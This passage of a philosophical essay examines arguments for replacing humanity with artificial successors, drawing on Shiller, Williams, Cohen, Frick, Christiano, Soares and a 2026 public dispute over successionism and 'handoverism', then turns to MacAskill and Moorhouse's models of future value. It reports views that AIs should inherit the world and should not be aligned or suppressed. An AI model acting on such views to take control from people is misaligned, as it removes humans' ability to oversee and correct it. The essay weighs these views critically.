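The fourth premise is the argument's main moral claim, and Shiller defends it by comparison with climate change. A serious climate policy affects where people work and whom they meet, and so which children are born. Someone born in a hotter world two centuries from now couldn't complain that a better policy would have improved their life, since under that policy they would never have existed. Most people still think it wrong to ruin the climate for a small gain. Shiller asks how someone could accept this and yet deny that there is any reason to make the distant future much better. The usual distinction between harming people and failing to help them doesn't apply, because each choice produces different people. We can compare only how well off the two populations would be. He adds that nearly every large policy has both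 good and bad effects on the distant future, so someone who counted only the bad ones would have to reject almost all of them.

This makes his argument harder to reject than one based on the total view. It relies only on the claim that the better-off of two possible populations is preferable, not on the claim that a world with more happy people is better. Many people who reject the total view accept the first claim when they think about the climate.

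The fifth premise is more vulnerable. Shiller treats the harm of extinction mainly as the discomfort of the last generations, but people also care about what happens after they die. Parents hope for grandchildren, and many people work to hand on a language, a faith or a farm. The end of all this could be a great loss to them even if they never felt lonely. Shiller would probably say that they should set this attachment aside to judge the argument fairly. But his principle exempts people from improvements that require too great a sacrifice from them, and it is hard to see why losing nearly everything they hoped to pass on shouldn't count.

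He answers three other objections. Some people think imperfection gives human life its depth. He replies that designers could give artificial minds whatever limits make a life better, and that humans are unlikely to have the ideal set by luck. Others would rather improve humans than replace them. He thinks starting afresh will be easier, since nobody designed human bodies to be easy to fix, and even a perfected human would need a lot of food and space. Others value humans for the variety they add to the world, but he expects artificial minds to vary far more.

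Shiller accepts that some readers will treat the conclusion as proof that one of the premises is false. He finds it very reasonable to doubt whether anyone could know that an artificial mind is conscious. That doubt matters more here than in most decisions, because a society that has died out to make room for machines can't correct its mistake if they turn out not to be conscious.

### Who predicts, who accepts and who recommends

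Shiller recommends replacement without predicting it, but other well-known writers on the subject began with a prediction. The roboticist Hans Moravec forecast in *Mind Children* (1988) that robots would overtake humans and inherit the future. In *Robot* (1999) he wrote that this didn't much alarm him, because he considered the machines humanity's offspring. He thought people should give the machines every advantage and bow out once humans had nothing left to contribute. He also expected that humans could arrange a comfortable retirement before they faded away, so his forecast includes a temporary human niche.

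Richard Sutton, who won the Turing Award for work on how machines learn from reward, is best described as accepting replacement. Slashdot's *AI's 'Cheerful Apocalyptics'* excerpts an interview in which he compares AIs to children and asks whether parents would want a button to turn off a child who did the wrong thing. When asked whether he would be at peace with AIs wiping out humanity, he said he saw nothing sacred in human DNA. He told Jacobin, for *Can Humanity Survive AI?* (2024), that humanity's light, meaning its understanding and consciousness, "can go on without meat humans". Yoshua Bengio, another Turing Award winner, told the magazine that people with such aims were playing dice with humanity's future and that he thought this should be a crime.

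Press coverage often blurs the difference between hoping for human extinction and accepting it. Despite its headline, Landymore's *Top AI Industry Figures Secretly Hoping AI Will Wipe Out Humankind* opens by saying only that some figures are fairly comfortable with the prospect. People can be at peace with their own death without hoping for it, and Sutton's remarks about human DNA could reflect either attitude.

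The entrepreneur Dan Faggella recommends replacement under certain conditions. He calls an AI a "worthy successor" if it is so capable and morally valuable that people would gladly let it, rather than humanity, decide the future of life. *AI is not your tool or slave. It is your successor* (Shapiro, 2026) summarises Faggella's view as a moral duty to bring about a superior species and then step aside. Shapiro once held a similar view and now rejects it, though he still finds the arguments compelling. One is that nothing in physics or engineering requires humans to remain superior to machines. This supports the prediction that machines will surpass humans, but it has no bearing on whether humans have a duty to create a successor and step aside.

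Moravec and Sutton both compare AIs to children, and Hanson argues in *Who Are Your "Descendants"?* that AIs are our descendants in a more literal sense. He says that in evolutionary theory, a thing's descendants are the similar things it causes to exist later, whether or not they share its DNA. He counts AIs as descendants because they inherit human culture. He observes that evolved creatures tend to be wary of rivals who live alongside them, even similar ones, but indulgent towards descendants, even very different ones. He therefore thinks people should treat AIs with a parent's indulgence.

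The definition is too broad to settle by itself how much anyone owes to an AI. Hanson accepts that it covers novels, computer viruses and even pebbles that other pebbles knock along, though he considers most of these poor descendants. His own tests for a descendant worth indulging include whether it does little harm to one's other descendants, and an AI lineage that left no room for human children would fail that test badly.

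### Loyalty to humans

Shiller compares attachment to one's own species with bias in favour of one's own sex or race. The philosopher Bernard Williams rejected this comparison in "The Human Prejudice", published posthumously in 2006. He thought that nothing is important to the universe. Things are important to creatures that care about them, and humans are important to one another. In ordinary life, he argued, "it's a human being" is a complete reason to save someone from a fire. He thought racists rarely offer skin colour as a reason so openly. They usually invent another reason, such as that their victims are stupid or dishonest, which other people can show to be false.

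Williams then imagines visitors from space who are benevolent, fair-minded and far-sighted. They study humanity closely and conclude that this part of the universe will never improve until humans are gone. Some humans might be persuaded and want to help, and Williams would ask them which side they were on. He thinks that loyalty to one's species, like loyalty to one's people, can be a good reason to resist, whatever the result of an impartial calculation.

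This loyalty gives humans a reason to keep humanity in existence. It doesn't imply that a world without humans would be worse from any other standpoint, and an artificial mind would have no reason to share it. It clearly supports preserving a niche, because Williams's visitors propose to remove humans. It might also support a larger share, since loyal people often want their own side to prosper as well as survive. But it doesn't settle how large that share should be, and loyalty can justify protecting a group without justifying its dominance over others.

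Artificial successors also differ from the visitors because people would make them, and might raise them, work with them and love them. Some humans would then feel that the successors were on their side. Williams's argument rests on what humans care about, so it would weaken if human loyalties changed.

### Conserving what already exists

In "Rescuing Conservatism" (2011), the philosopher G. A. Cohen gave an argument that doesn't depend on taking sides. He argued that people have reason to keep existing valuable things even when they could replace them with something somewhat better. Someone who would happily burn a fine painting they own for a slightly finer one values only the amount of beauty on the wall, not the painting itself. Cohen thought that many people value particular things for more than the amount of value in them, and that they are right to. He accepted that a large enough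 gain could justify a replacement, but thought a small one could not.

Shiller treats humans much as the owner treats the painting, considering how much wellbeing the same resources could produce and giving no weight to the fact that humanity already exists. On Cohen's view, that fact has some weight. Shiller could reply that the gain from replacement would be large enough to outweigh it, particularly if the gain lasted for billions of years. This reply works only if people have to choose between humanity and the gain. If a society can keep humanity and still get nearly all the benefit, there is very little extra gain to weigh against the loss of humanity.

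The number of humans that would satisfy Cohen depends on which valuable things exist. A few thousand people on an island would preserve the species but lose most of its roughly 7,000 languages and nearly all its cities, religions, crafts and music. Keeping those would take a population closer to today's, and probably the whole Earth. Cohen's argument therefore supports a generous niche, but not a human claim to distant galaxies, where nothing human exists to conserve. If anything, it counts against settlers, human or not, who would destroy valuable features of those galaxies.

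Cohen's principle would also protect artificial minds as soon as they existed, so humans who regretted making them couldn't use it to justify switching them off and restoring the old world.

### The survival of humanity

In "On the Survival of Humanity" (2017), Johann Frick proposes that extinction would be bad because humanity is valuable for its own sake. Humans use complex language, reason, respond to moral demands, make and enjoy art, do science, and have a sense of their own history. The fitting response to this kind of value, he thinks, is to preserve what has it. Frick can't explain the badness of extinction by adding up the happiness that would be lost, since he doesn't believe that people have a reason to create new lives just because those lives would be happy.

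Preserving something valuable doesn't require making as much of it as possible. People who value tigers want there always to be tigers, but few want as many as the Earth could hold. A small human population would therefore be enough for Frick's argument, provided it was large enough to keep science, art and history going and its members had good lives.

It would also need to last. A single settlement could too easily die out, which gives the argument a limited reason to favour a larger share. If each settlement had a 10% chance of dying out over some long period, independently of the others, ten settlements would have only a one in ten billion chance of all dying out. A few star systems would provide nearly all the possible safety. Spreading further would protect very little against a danger that could reach every settlement, such as successors who turned hostile.

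The harder question for Frick is why the beings who survive have to be human. Artificial successors could have every capacity on his list, perhaps to a higher degree. Danaher makes a similar point about meaning in *Why we should create artificial offspring*. People's projects may depend on the belief that human-like lives will continue after their deaths, and he thinks artificial offspring could help provide this "collective afterlife". That is a reason to create artificial offspring but not to stop having human children.

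If the capacities are what make humanity valuable, good successors would preserve the value and Frick would have no objection to replacement. To object, he would have to say that part of the value belongs to this particular species, with its own history. His position would then be close to Cohen's and open to Shiller's complaint that nobody has explained what is so special about being natural. A defender could answer that many things owe part of their value to their history. For example, a perfect copy of a medieval cathedral may be as beautiful as the original but less worth saving.

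| Reason to keep humans | Would a small population satisfy it? | Does it support a large share? |
|---|---|---|
| Loyalty to one's own species (Williams) | It would prevent the worst betrayal | Possibly, but with no definite amount |
| Keeping existing valuable things (Cohen) | Only if it kept most human cultures alive | No, beyond roughly the Earth |
| Humanity's value for its own sake (Frick) | Yes, if it was secure and its members lived well | Only a little, for safety |

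### What would make a successor worth having

The discussion so far rests on Shiller's assumption that the successors would live well. In 2018, Christiano asked how far we could rely on this if developers failed to give a powerful AI the aims they intended. He called an AI a good successor if he would rather hand it the universe than take a gamble with a 10% chance of extinction and a 90% chance of an AI that did what people wanted. If extinction is worth 0 and the successful outcome is worth 1, the gamble is worth 0.9, so a good successor must have a v(O), the value that nonhuman minds produce per unit of resources, of at least 0.9.

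He roughly guessed that an unaligned AI pursuing its own ends would recover about 25% of the value that people lost by building it, though he thought further reflection could lower this to zero or raise it above 90%. By that estimate, the average unaligned AI falls far short of a good successor. He still thought many kinds of AI might be good successors, and he considered the question of which ones perhaps the most important in moral philosophy.

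Christiano warned against confusing an AI that deserves kindness with an AI that wants good things. A machine might be conscious, and therefore wrong to mistreat, but still want to fill the galaxies with something worthless. The distant future depends much more on what the machine wants than on whether it deserves kindness. He also offered an alternative to comparing AIs with children. People create corporations too, and an automated PepsiCo spreading through space to maximise some leftover measure of profit is as easy to imagine as an artificial child making strange art. He feared that developers would soon be able to build AIs that seemed more sympathetic than any human, and that anyone who doubted them would look like a monster.

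He described a scheme, which he admitted was insane, to show that some unaligned AIs could be good successors. A civilisation simulates a planet like its own until intelligent life evolves there, checks that these beings are decent enough to do the same for others, and then hands them the real world. If every decent civilisation did this instead of risking extinction, each would in effect give up its own world and receive another's, so little of value would be lost. The scheme is impractical, but it makes it plausible that a mind could be a good successor without human ancestry or any instruction to serve human wishes, if it arose in a similar way to humans and was similarly decent.

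Christiano nevertheless preferred to build an AI that does what people want, even if a good successor was available. Handing over the universe can't be undone, while people who keep control can think for another thousand years and still hand over later. This is an argument for humans controlling a large share of the universe. A village that controlled only its own fields might discover that the AIs around it weren't conscious, but could do nothing about it.

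### Why an open-minded person might still be pessimistic

In a 2022 essay, Soares hopes that people will befriend digital minds, meet aliens, and perhaps replace themselves with new kinds of being. But he expects that an AI built with anything like present methods would turn the reachable universe into a wasteland.

He compares four ways the future might go. In the best, people direct superintelligent AI towards what they would want on reflection. Second is a future in which humans somehow never build superintelligence, third is one shaped by a random alien species that has solved its own problems with AI, and last is one shaped by an AI whose makers failed to control its aims. He suspects that value falls by a large factor at each step. If each drop were tenfold, for example, the aliens would produce a hundredth of the value of the best future and the AI a thousandth.

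Soares ranks aliens above AI because of where their goals would come from. Evolution favors creatures that leave descendants, and in humans this led to love of children, friendship, play and curiosity. A similar process might produce similar concerns in aliens. Developers reward AIs for solving whatever problems make them more capable, and he sees little reason for that to produce the same concerns.

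Soares also doubts that intelligence requires consciousness. He imagines a time machine that tries random sequences of actions, resetting the universe after each failure, until one sequence fills the universe with paperclips. The machine would seem to overcome every obstacle cunningly, although it never thinks or feels. No one can build such a device, so the example shows only that achieving difficult goals is different from having experiences. A machine that has to plan in advance might need something closer to a mind. Soares is about 90% confident that fewer than 1% of randomly made superintelligences would be conscious.

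None of this depends on preferring humans. Someone who cares equally about every being that can flourish still wants such beings to exist and to have lives worth living. Suppose a good future requires ten separate things, such as consciousness, more joy than pain, variety, friendship and freedom from cruelty. If an AI's aims had an independent, even chance of including each one, they would include all ten about one time in a thousand. Even someone who cares about all minds would therefore be disappointed by almost every such AI.

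The result depends heavily on the odds. If each item had a 90% chance, all ten would be present about 35% of the time. The chances might also be linked, so that an AI with one of the ten would be likely to have the others. And a future that lacked one item might still be worth a great deal. *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs* argues that this kind of pessimism often rests on a stereotype of AIs as alien machines with random goals. Today's systems learn from an enormous amount of human writing, so they are more familiar with human concerns than any alien would be. Soares could answer that a swindler is familiar with people's concerns too. The most important factual question in this dispute is probably whether training makes AIs care about such things or only makes them good at predicting people who do.

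Soares agrees with Williams that values have no source outside the minds that hold them. Williams concluded that humans are entitled to favour humans, but Soares points out that concern for all beings is also a human value, so people can act on it without claiming that the universe requires it. He imagines ant-like aliens about to destroy a gentle, less advanced species, and says that humans should protect the victims even if the aliens see nothing wrong, since respecting other minds doesn't require being indifferent to what they do.

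For the same reason, he cares what share of the stars humans hold. If humans held three times as many stars as the ant-like aliens, he wouldn't hand over a third of them to make the division equal, because he expects human stars to contain more of what matters, including by the standards of someone who cares about all minds. But he also thinks the universe would be richer if humans had alien neighbours than if they were alone. If contact between different kinds of mind is valuable in itself, a future with only successors might likewise be poorer than one where they had humans to talk to.

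### Successors with a human reserve

The obvious compromise is to create the successors and keep some humans as well. At the end of his reply about diversity, Shiller allows that keeping a "token number" of humans in small communities would be consistent with the spirit of his proposal. He thinks that if a species has value in itself, a small number of its members is enough to secure that value.

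This concession matters more than its position in the paper suggests. Shiller's main argument for replacement is that successors would use resources better. That is a reason not to give humans a large share, but hardly a reason to deny them a small reserve, which would use very little. Shiller wrote mainly about the resources of one planet, where eight billion people take up a lot of room. A reserve of a few million would take up much less, and a civilisation with other stars to use would lose little by leaving the Earth to humans.

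He has one argument that applies even to a tiny reserve, which is that it may be unfair to create beings who are worse off just to make the world more diverse. For instance, valuing what disabled people contribute to society doesn't entitle anyone to cause disabilities. If human lives are much worse than the lives that could take their place, each child born in the reserve gets a poor deal so that others can have a more diverse world.

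That would be a serious objection to a reserve run as an exhibit. The objection is much weaker if people in the reserve have children for the usual reasons and the children are glad to be alive. A child of the reserve could not have been born as one of the successors, so that child's only alternative was never to exist. Shiller could reply that, under his principle, people should choose the better-off population even when no individual is wronged. But he also accepts that a right to reproductive freedom may allow people to have natural children. If some people keep using that right, a human reserve will exist without anyone having planned it.

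The reserve could also let its members leave. If the successors' lives really are much better, people who grew up in the reserve could ask to become more like them. Those who stayed would then have chosen a human life knowing they had an alternative.

Another difficulty is that Shiller claims two advantages that can't both apply to the same land. In a footnote, he says the case for removing all animal life from the Earth and using the resources for artificial minds is about as plausible as the case for replacing humans, because life in the wild involves so much suffering. Elsewhere he says that an artificial population could let most of the Earth return to its natural state, and he counts this as a gain for diversity.

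People who support replacement on other grounds may find a reserve even easier to accept. In the discussion of *Alignment and succession the ideology of successionism*, a reader sympathetic to successionism describes an artificial forest that is better than many natural ones. The reader would be delighted for it to exist and replace some poorer forests, but wouldn't want it to replace every forest on Earth, because variety has value. The same attitude towards minds favours having both successors and a human reserve.

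Once the successors have excellent lives and almost all the resources, it is hard to find a reason to remove the last small group of humans, and there are at least three reasons to keep it. A small group could satisfy Williams's and Frick's reasons, but Cohen's requires a population large enough to keep most human cultures alive. A strict maximiser of wellbeing would still remove the last humans for a slight gain in happiness, as in the Milky Way case.

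### The public dispute over successionism

These arguments reached a wider audience in 2026, when Vox published *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity*, which describes an invitation-only symposium on the idea of a worthy successor. One speaker, former congressman Brad Carson, said he instead wanted AI to remain a tool for human flourishing. The article calls supporters of replacement "AI successionists" and urges readers to develop a new humanism before the successionists win.

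According to the article's definition, successionists consider AI humanity's rightful heir. They think it is wrong to suppress AIs, or even to align them with human values, because AIs might become people's moral superiors. They would hand the world over to AIs even if humans died out. A person could hold some of these claims without the others. Shiller, for instance, wants designers to choose the successors' characters with great care, so he has little reason to object to giving them good values.

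Torres (2026), in *"AI Successionism" Is Dangerously Misleading*, objects that the label is too narrow. Many people in the technology industry reject the label but still want posthumans to take over from the human species. They hope to become these posthumans themselves, with the help of aligned AI, by uploading their minds or merging them with machines. The Nation's *The "Merge" With AI Has Already Begun* gives Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, as an example. He has said that OpenAI wants to build tools to elevate people and "not entities to replace them", but in 2017 he wrote that humans could either start digital intelligence and then fade away, or work out how to merge with it.

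A universe of uploaded humans or humanity's faithful digital heirs could meet the share standard while failing the niche standard. A universe of unrelated AIs would fail both unless the AIs happened to share human values. But people can merge with machines without requiring everyone else to, so wanting to become posthuman is compatible with keeping a reserve for those who refuse.

In October 2026, Elon Musk posted that spreading superintelligence to the stars would be a great success for a "biological bootloader", meaning a species that serves to start the next one. Torres (2026), in *Would the Singularity Foment War?*, reports that many readers took this as a call to replace humanity, and that the AI critic Gary Marcus called it terrifying. The post doesn't mention what should happen to humans afterwards, but it counts the spread of superintelligence as a success without requiring that any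 humans survive.

Truthdig's *Team Human vs. Team Posthuman* distinguishes supporters of replacement from philosophical pessimists and radical environmentalists, who want humans to disappear without leaving similar creatures behind. It places Google's co-founder Larry Page among those who would welcome replacement by machines. Kulveit's *The Memetics of AI Successionism* suggests that the idea might spread because thinking about the dangers of AI is painful, and believing that replacement is noble or inevitable relieves the pain. That is a good reason for people to be suspicious of their own enthusiasm, but it doesn't show that the belief is false, and the belief that everything will turn out well is also comforting.

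By November the argument had moved to "handoverism", the view that people should let AIs take charge. Teslo (2026), in *Handing over humanity*, describes someone at a leading AI company who saw no alternative to rule by a hopefully benevolent AI and thought it much better than everyone dying. *Being Against Handoverism*, a survey of the dispute, finds no good alternative plan except not building superintelligent AI. Such a handover would end human control but could leave every human alive, and someone might accept it because it protects a human niche.

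In a 2019 study of how ordinary people judge extinction, the psychologist Stefan Schubert and colleagues asked members of the British public to compare three outcomes: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80% of people, and one that kills everyone. Only about a quarter thought the step from 80% to everyone was worse than the step from no deaths to 80%. Most seemed to be thinking mainly of the deaths. When the catastrophe killed nobody but left people unable to have children, which is closer to Shiller's proposal, nearly half judged the final step worse. When the researchers told participants that survivors would go on to build a very long and much better future, about three quarters did.

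The last result could support either side of the argument over replacement. People who care most about a long and wonderful future might accept one that belonged to artificial successors, or they might care about it only because its inhabitants would be human. None of the scenarios included successors, so the answers don't show which view people held. A survey could test this by describing the same wonderful future twice, once with a small human population and once with no humans.

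## Full human control and a future that still falls short

In most of the futures described so far, humans lose nearly all of the universe to other minds. But even if no AI seizes power, no faster-growing kind of mind crowds humans out, and people decide what happens to every galaxy within reach, they could still waste most of what they control.

*No Easy Eutopia* (Moorhouse and MacAskill, 2025), an essay for the research organisation Forethought, describes one such future, which it calls common-sense utopia. A hundred billion people are alive at any time, on Earth or elsewhere if they like, and all are wonderfully happy. They can do almost anything that doesn't harm others, and they choose among many cultures. Bargaining has replaced war. The Earth is a natural paradise again, and animals and artificial minds suffer very little. This future also meets the niche standard, but Moorhouse and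 MacAskill think it may be worth only a small fraction of what humanity could achieve.

### Measuring value with gambles

They value futures on a scale where near-term extinction is 0 and the "best feasible future", one at the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go, is 1. To value any other future, a person compares having it for certain with a gamble that brings the best feasible future with probability p and extinction otherwise. The future's value is the p at which the two are equally good. For example, someone gives common-sense utopia a value of 0.8 if they think it is exactly as good as an 80% chance of the best feasible future and a 20% chance of extinction.

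A future worth more than 0.5 counts as "mostly great", and one worth more than 0.9 is a "eutopia". Common-sense utopia is a world without war or misery. Anyone who denies that it is mostly great should hope for a 60% chance of eutopia and a 40% chance of extinction over the certainty of common-sense utopia. The gamble has an expected value of at least 0.54 (0.6 times 0.9), while common-sense utopia would be worth no more than 0.5.

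Moorhouse and MacAskill admit that this is hard to believe. In *How hard to achieve is eutopia?* (2025), a summary of the essay, they consider a harsher gamble, with a 10% chance of the best future and a 90% chance of extinction within a few hundred years. Their intuition strongly favours a guaranteed common-sense utopia, but they conclude this intuition is mistaken. A footnote to *No Easy Eutopia* adds that hoping for a gamble is different from choosing it, since someone might believe the gamble has more value and still think it very wrong to risk other people's lives on it.

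The measure also combines how bad extinction would be for the people it kills with how far a future falls short of the best one, and people may want to judge these separately. Anyone who thinks extinction is dreadful for the people it kills will give every pleasant future a score close to 1, however much better the best future might be. The summary removes some of this effect by placing extinction a few hundred years away, so that nobody now alive would die in it.

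### What the happy inhabitants might miss

The most obvious shortfall is population size. Newberry estimated that the Sun's energy could support 20 quintillion biological humans, and a population of a hundred billion is five billionths of that. The other stars are empty. If people could have settled them and decided not to, humans still control them, but on the total view nearly all the possible value is missing. The inhabitants would have no reason to notice, because adding people to a society doesn't make its existing members better off.

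Making the population larger does not reliably solve the problem either. Suppose one future contains a trillion lives with a wellbeing of 5 each, and another contains a billion lives with a wellbeing of 100 each. On the total view, the first is 50 times better. On a critical-level view, a life adds value only to the extent that its wellbeing exceeds some threshold, and subtracts value if its wellbeing is below that threshold. With a threshold of 10, the first future scores minus 5 trillion and the second plus 90 billion.

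Digital minds present a similar difficulty. People might own them as they now own software. Common-sense utopia contains little suffering by definition, but its digital minds might still have far worse lives than they could have had, and owning them might be wrong even if they enjoyed their work. If death is bad in itself, switching them off after each task might be a moral disaster. But if people gave digital minds the vote, those minds could soon outvote humans, and anyone who thinks human values have special importance might then think almost everything had been lost.

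A civilisation could also be wrong about what makes a life go well. Today the main theories of wellbeing have mostly the same practical implications, since health, money and education help people to get pleasure, friendship and whatever else they want. But an advanced civilisation could pursue one theory to its limit, for example by building "happiness machines" that feel constant bliss but never learn or choose anything. An objective-list theorist would consider such lives nearly worthless. If pleasure is all that matters, however, a civilisation of artists and scholars would be wasting resources that could have supported these machines.

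People would also have to decide how to divide up space. Letting whoever reaches a galaxy first keep it might leave a few people owning nearly everything, while equal shares may give much of space to people who have no use for it. Moorhouse and MacAskill also worry about how people weigh the future against the present. Someone who values each year 2% less than the one before would make next year one unit better even if that made every year from three centuries on half a unit worse. Over a million years, that trade would lose about half a million units.

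Moorhouse and MacAskill use history to show that people can live among such errors without seeing them. Since farming began, most people have lived in societies with slavery, the subjugation of women or similar wrongs, which often seemed natural even to the victims. They think the present is no exception. The suffering of tens of billions of farmed animals a year may cancel most of the gains in human wellbeing, and today's world also looks like a catastrophe from many other moral outlooks. Opponents of abortion, for example, see one in the more than 70 million abortions a year. These outlooks contradict one another, so they can't all be right, but they give reason to doubt that contentment is a sign of having got the important things right.

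### Value as a product

One serious flaw could spoil an otherwise excellent future if value works like multiplication. Suppose it depends on five things, such as happiness, freedom, diversity, the treatment of digital minds and the use of space, each scored from 0 to 1:

V = f₁ × f₂ × f₃ × f₄ × f₅

A civilisation that scores 0.7 on all five has a V of only about 0.17. To reach 0.5, it needs about 0.87 on each. A single very low score can also make the product small even when the other scores are high. In an example from the essay, scores of 0.94, 0.98, 0.03, 0.89, 0.99 and 0.87 average 0.78 but multiply to only 0.021.

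Moorhouse and MacAskill then assume that each of five scores is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. In this model, the average future is worth about 0.03, and a future better than three quarters of the others is worth only 0.034. About one future in 1,300 is worth more than 0.5.

The model assumes that the five scores are independent, and its result depends heavily on this. If a wise society tends to get everything right and a foolish one everything wrong, the scores will be correlated. In the extreme case where all five are always equal, the average future is worth one sixth, more than five times as much as with independent scores, even though the average of each score is the same.

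Carl Shulman raised a related objection in the discussion of the summary. He argued that if the future is extremely fragile, fixing one factor leaves many others wrong, and the result is still a near-total failure. He thought there was far more to gain in worlds where things tend to go right, by preventing something like a whimsical permanent dictatorship from ruining them. MacAskill replied that the benefit of fixing one factor depends on how many there are. With a hundred factors at 0.7, V is about 3×10^-16, and raising one of them to 1 hardly helps. With five, the same change lifts V from 0.17 to 0.24.

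*Thoughts on William MacAskill's "Better Futures"*, a critique of the whole series, objects that the scores can't go below zero. A civilisation might spread suffering wildlife across the galaxies or punish wrongdoers without limit, which would make its future worse than nothing. Giving humanity more power could then do harm. This is a serious gap in the model, and allowing negative scores wouldn't fix it, because two negative scores multiply to a positive one.

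### Fussy and easygoing views

A person could reply that they are easier to please. Moorhouse and MacAskill call a moral view "easygoing" if a wide range of futures are mostly great by its standards, and "fussy" if very few are. More precisely, a view is fussy if the chance of a mostly-great future by its standards is less than about 1%, assuming that civilisation survives and that people try no harder than today to find out what is best and bring it about.

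The essay begins with unbounded views, which set no upper limit on value. Linear views of this kind are fussy for two reasons. First, nearly all reachable resources have to be used, so an ideal society that filled only the Milky Way would achieve one 20-billionth of the possible value. Second, the resources have to serve almost exactly the right purpose, since the best uses are probably far better than ordinary good ones. As evidence, the essay cites a survey in which more than half of respondents said their most intense experience was at least twice as intense as their second most intense. The survey shows how widely human experiences vary, but it is weak evidence for a claim about all possible uses of resources.

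Views on which value grows faster than resources are even fussier, and Moorhouse and MacAskill find them very implausible. On such a view, it would be worth accepting a high risk of extinction for a chance to settle space slightly faster. They think views on which value grows more slowly than resources but never reaches a ceiling have most of the problems of both linear and bounded views.

Bounded views look more promising for the niche, but this depends on what the ceiling applies to. If it applies to the value of the whole universe, the view behaves like a linear one. The universe is probably so large that it contains vast numbers of alien civilisations, so humans could add only a tiny fraction to its total. Over such a small range the value curve is almost straight, and the last human galaxy adds practically as much value as the first.

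To avoid this, a view has to put the ceiling on the difference that humanity makes, and set it low enough for humanity to approach. Awkwardly, such "difference-making" views can prefer one option to another even when the second gives the universe at least as good a chance of reaching any given level of value.

The next choice is how to combine good and bad. Let the value of x star systems of flourishing be x / (x + 1), which approaches 1 but never reaches it, and let x star systems of misery have the value -x / (x + 1). Suppose we compare a future with ten good systems and one bad one to a future with five good systems and no bad ones.

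| How the view combines good and bad | Ten good, one bad | Five good, none bad |
|---|---|---|
| Apply the curve to each separately, then add | 0.41 | 0.83 |
| Subtract bad from good, then apply the curve | 0.90 | 0.83 |

Separate counting makes a view extremely sensitive to misery. If one star system is enough for flourishing to get halfway to the ceiling, it is also enough for misery to get halfway to the floor. A civilisation that fills every reachable star therefore fails to be mostly great if more than about one part in 10^22 of its resources goes to bad ends. The same fraction of the world's present wealth, which the essay puts at $400 trillion, is about four millionths of a cent.

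Joint counting, which first subtracts the bad from the good, is the only easygoing option left, but it also has a strange result. A future with a million galaxies of misery and a million galaxies of joy scores zero, yet adding one happy star system would make it count as mostly great.

Both methods also have trouble with very bad futures. If there is a limit on how low a future can score, a world near that limit can hardly score worse, so almost unlimited extra suffering would be acceptable in exchange for a small benefit. If there is no limit, extinction starts to look attractive. In one of the essay's examples, the worst future scores minus 10,000, so a one in 10,000 chance of it cancels out an almost certain eutopia.

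For the human niche, the results are as follows, assuming that nothing of value or disvalue exists in the rest of the reachable universe.

| Kind of view | Verdict in the essay | Could a small niche be nearly the best outcome? |
|---|---|---|
| Unbounded and linear | Fussy | No |
| Bounded, ceiling on the whole universe | Fussy, since nearly linear | No |
| Bounded, high ceiling on humanity's difference | Fussy, since nearly linear | No |
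| Bounded, low ceiling on humanity's difference, good and bad counted separately | Fussy about anything bad | Yes, if it contains very little misery |
| Bounded, low ceiling on humanity's difference, good and bad counted jointly | Easygoing | Yes, if good clearly outweighs bad |

The fourth row shows that a fussy view can still favour a niche. On the curve above, one star system without misery scores 0.5. A human civilisation that fills every reachable star and devotes only a billionth of its resources to bad ends scores almost zero, because its score for good is near the maximum, its score for bad is near the minimum, and the two nearly cancel. Someone with this view should prefer the single star system to full human control.

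The answers change if posthuman minds fill the rest of the cosmos. On a linear view, a human niche alongside minds that use their galaxies very well could be part of the best possible future. If humans built those minds, any misery the minds suffered would be part of the difference humanity made.

Moorhouse and MacAskill conclude that easygoing views are a narrow and implausible group. A reader, OscarD, proposed another candidate, which multiplies average wellbeing by a function of population that levels off. This avoids the sudden jump, since one more happy star hardly affects the average. MacAskill answered that the economist Yew-Kwang Ng had already proposed the simplest view of this type. He added that this view too has to be difference-making and would probably make near-term extinction look very good.

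But the essay sorts only views that can rank every pair of possible futures and that obey the standard rules for comparing gambles. Many person-affecting views don't meet these conditions, and neither does plain loyalty to one's own species. These are among the main reasons people care about a niche, so the essay doesn't address much of the support for the niche standard. The number of ways to write down a view also doesn't show how likely it is to be true. If common-sense utopia seems nearly ideal on reflection, that is evidence for views that rate it as nearly ideal.

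Someone unsure which view is right could average the values that the views assign. Suppose three equally likely views value common-sense utopia at 0.0001, 0.8 and 0.8. The average is about 0.53, so the 60–40 gamble on the best future would be slightly better. Moorhouse and MacAskill distrust this average because it assumes that the difference in value between extinction and the best future is the same on every view. In the 1920s, astronomers learned that the universe was vastly larger than they had thought. Under this method, that discovery would have cut the influence of linear views on everyday choices to less than a billionth, which seems absurd.

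The essay's preferred methods give linear views more weight, but they still produce conflicting results. One option in the essay offers a 90% chance of common-sense utopia, with 5% each for eutopia and extinction. Another offers a 70% chance of eutopia, a 20% chance of extinction and a 10% chance of dystopia. One method slightly favours the safer option, while another strongly favours the riskier one.

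### Would humans agree on what is good?

People can hit a narrow target if they aim at it. Very few arrangements of metal can fly, but aeroplanes are common because engineers looked for the arrangements that can. In Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), Moorhouse and MacAskill ask whether people who controlled the future would look for what is best and find it. They were surprised by how many early readers thought that even a world dictator would have a good chance of doing so.

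People already seem to agree about a good deal, but mostly about things that are useful for almost any purpose, like health and wealth. Once everyone has plenty of these, people will have to decide what to use them for. Two people who walk ten metres from the same spot are still close together, whichever way they went, but after a hundred miles even a slight difference in direction will have put them far apart. People's moral views could diverge in the same way, because moral reflection is still at an early stage and future people might also redesign their own minds as it continues.

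Past moral progress offers limited comfort too. People judge it by present-day values, so history naturally appears to lead towards them. Much of that progress also came from oppressed groups who protested and organised. Chickens and people who will never exist can't do that, and designers could build digital servants that never complain.

Superintelligent advisers could correct factual mistakes and find arguments that no human would think of. But people would choose their own advisers, much as politicians choose ones who share their outlook, and might ignore advice they disliked. In a 2026 online discussion, *Better futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse*, one participant feared that AI might become better at persuading people than at philosophy, because training works best where someone can quickly check the answers. Another replied that AI systems had been fairly good at philosophy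 so far.

People may give little away even after they have satisfied their own needs. Forethought's essay estimates that billionaires hold about $16 trillion, which would earn $800 billion a year at a 5% return, and that they give away about $50 billion a year, or 6% of that return. They could give far more without any loss of comfort. People with more galaxies than they need might likewise keep acquiring them for the sake of collecting, or want to build a grander monument than a rival's.

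The deepest reason for doubt concerns the nature of morality. If moral facts exist independently of what anyone thinks, they may be so strange that people who learn them don't want to act on them. If there are no such facts, nothing leads different people to the same answer. Even two committed hedonists would have to agree on which of countless possible experiences is best and what kind of mind produces it with the fewest resources.

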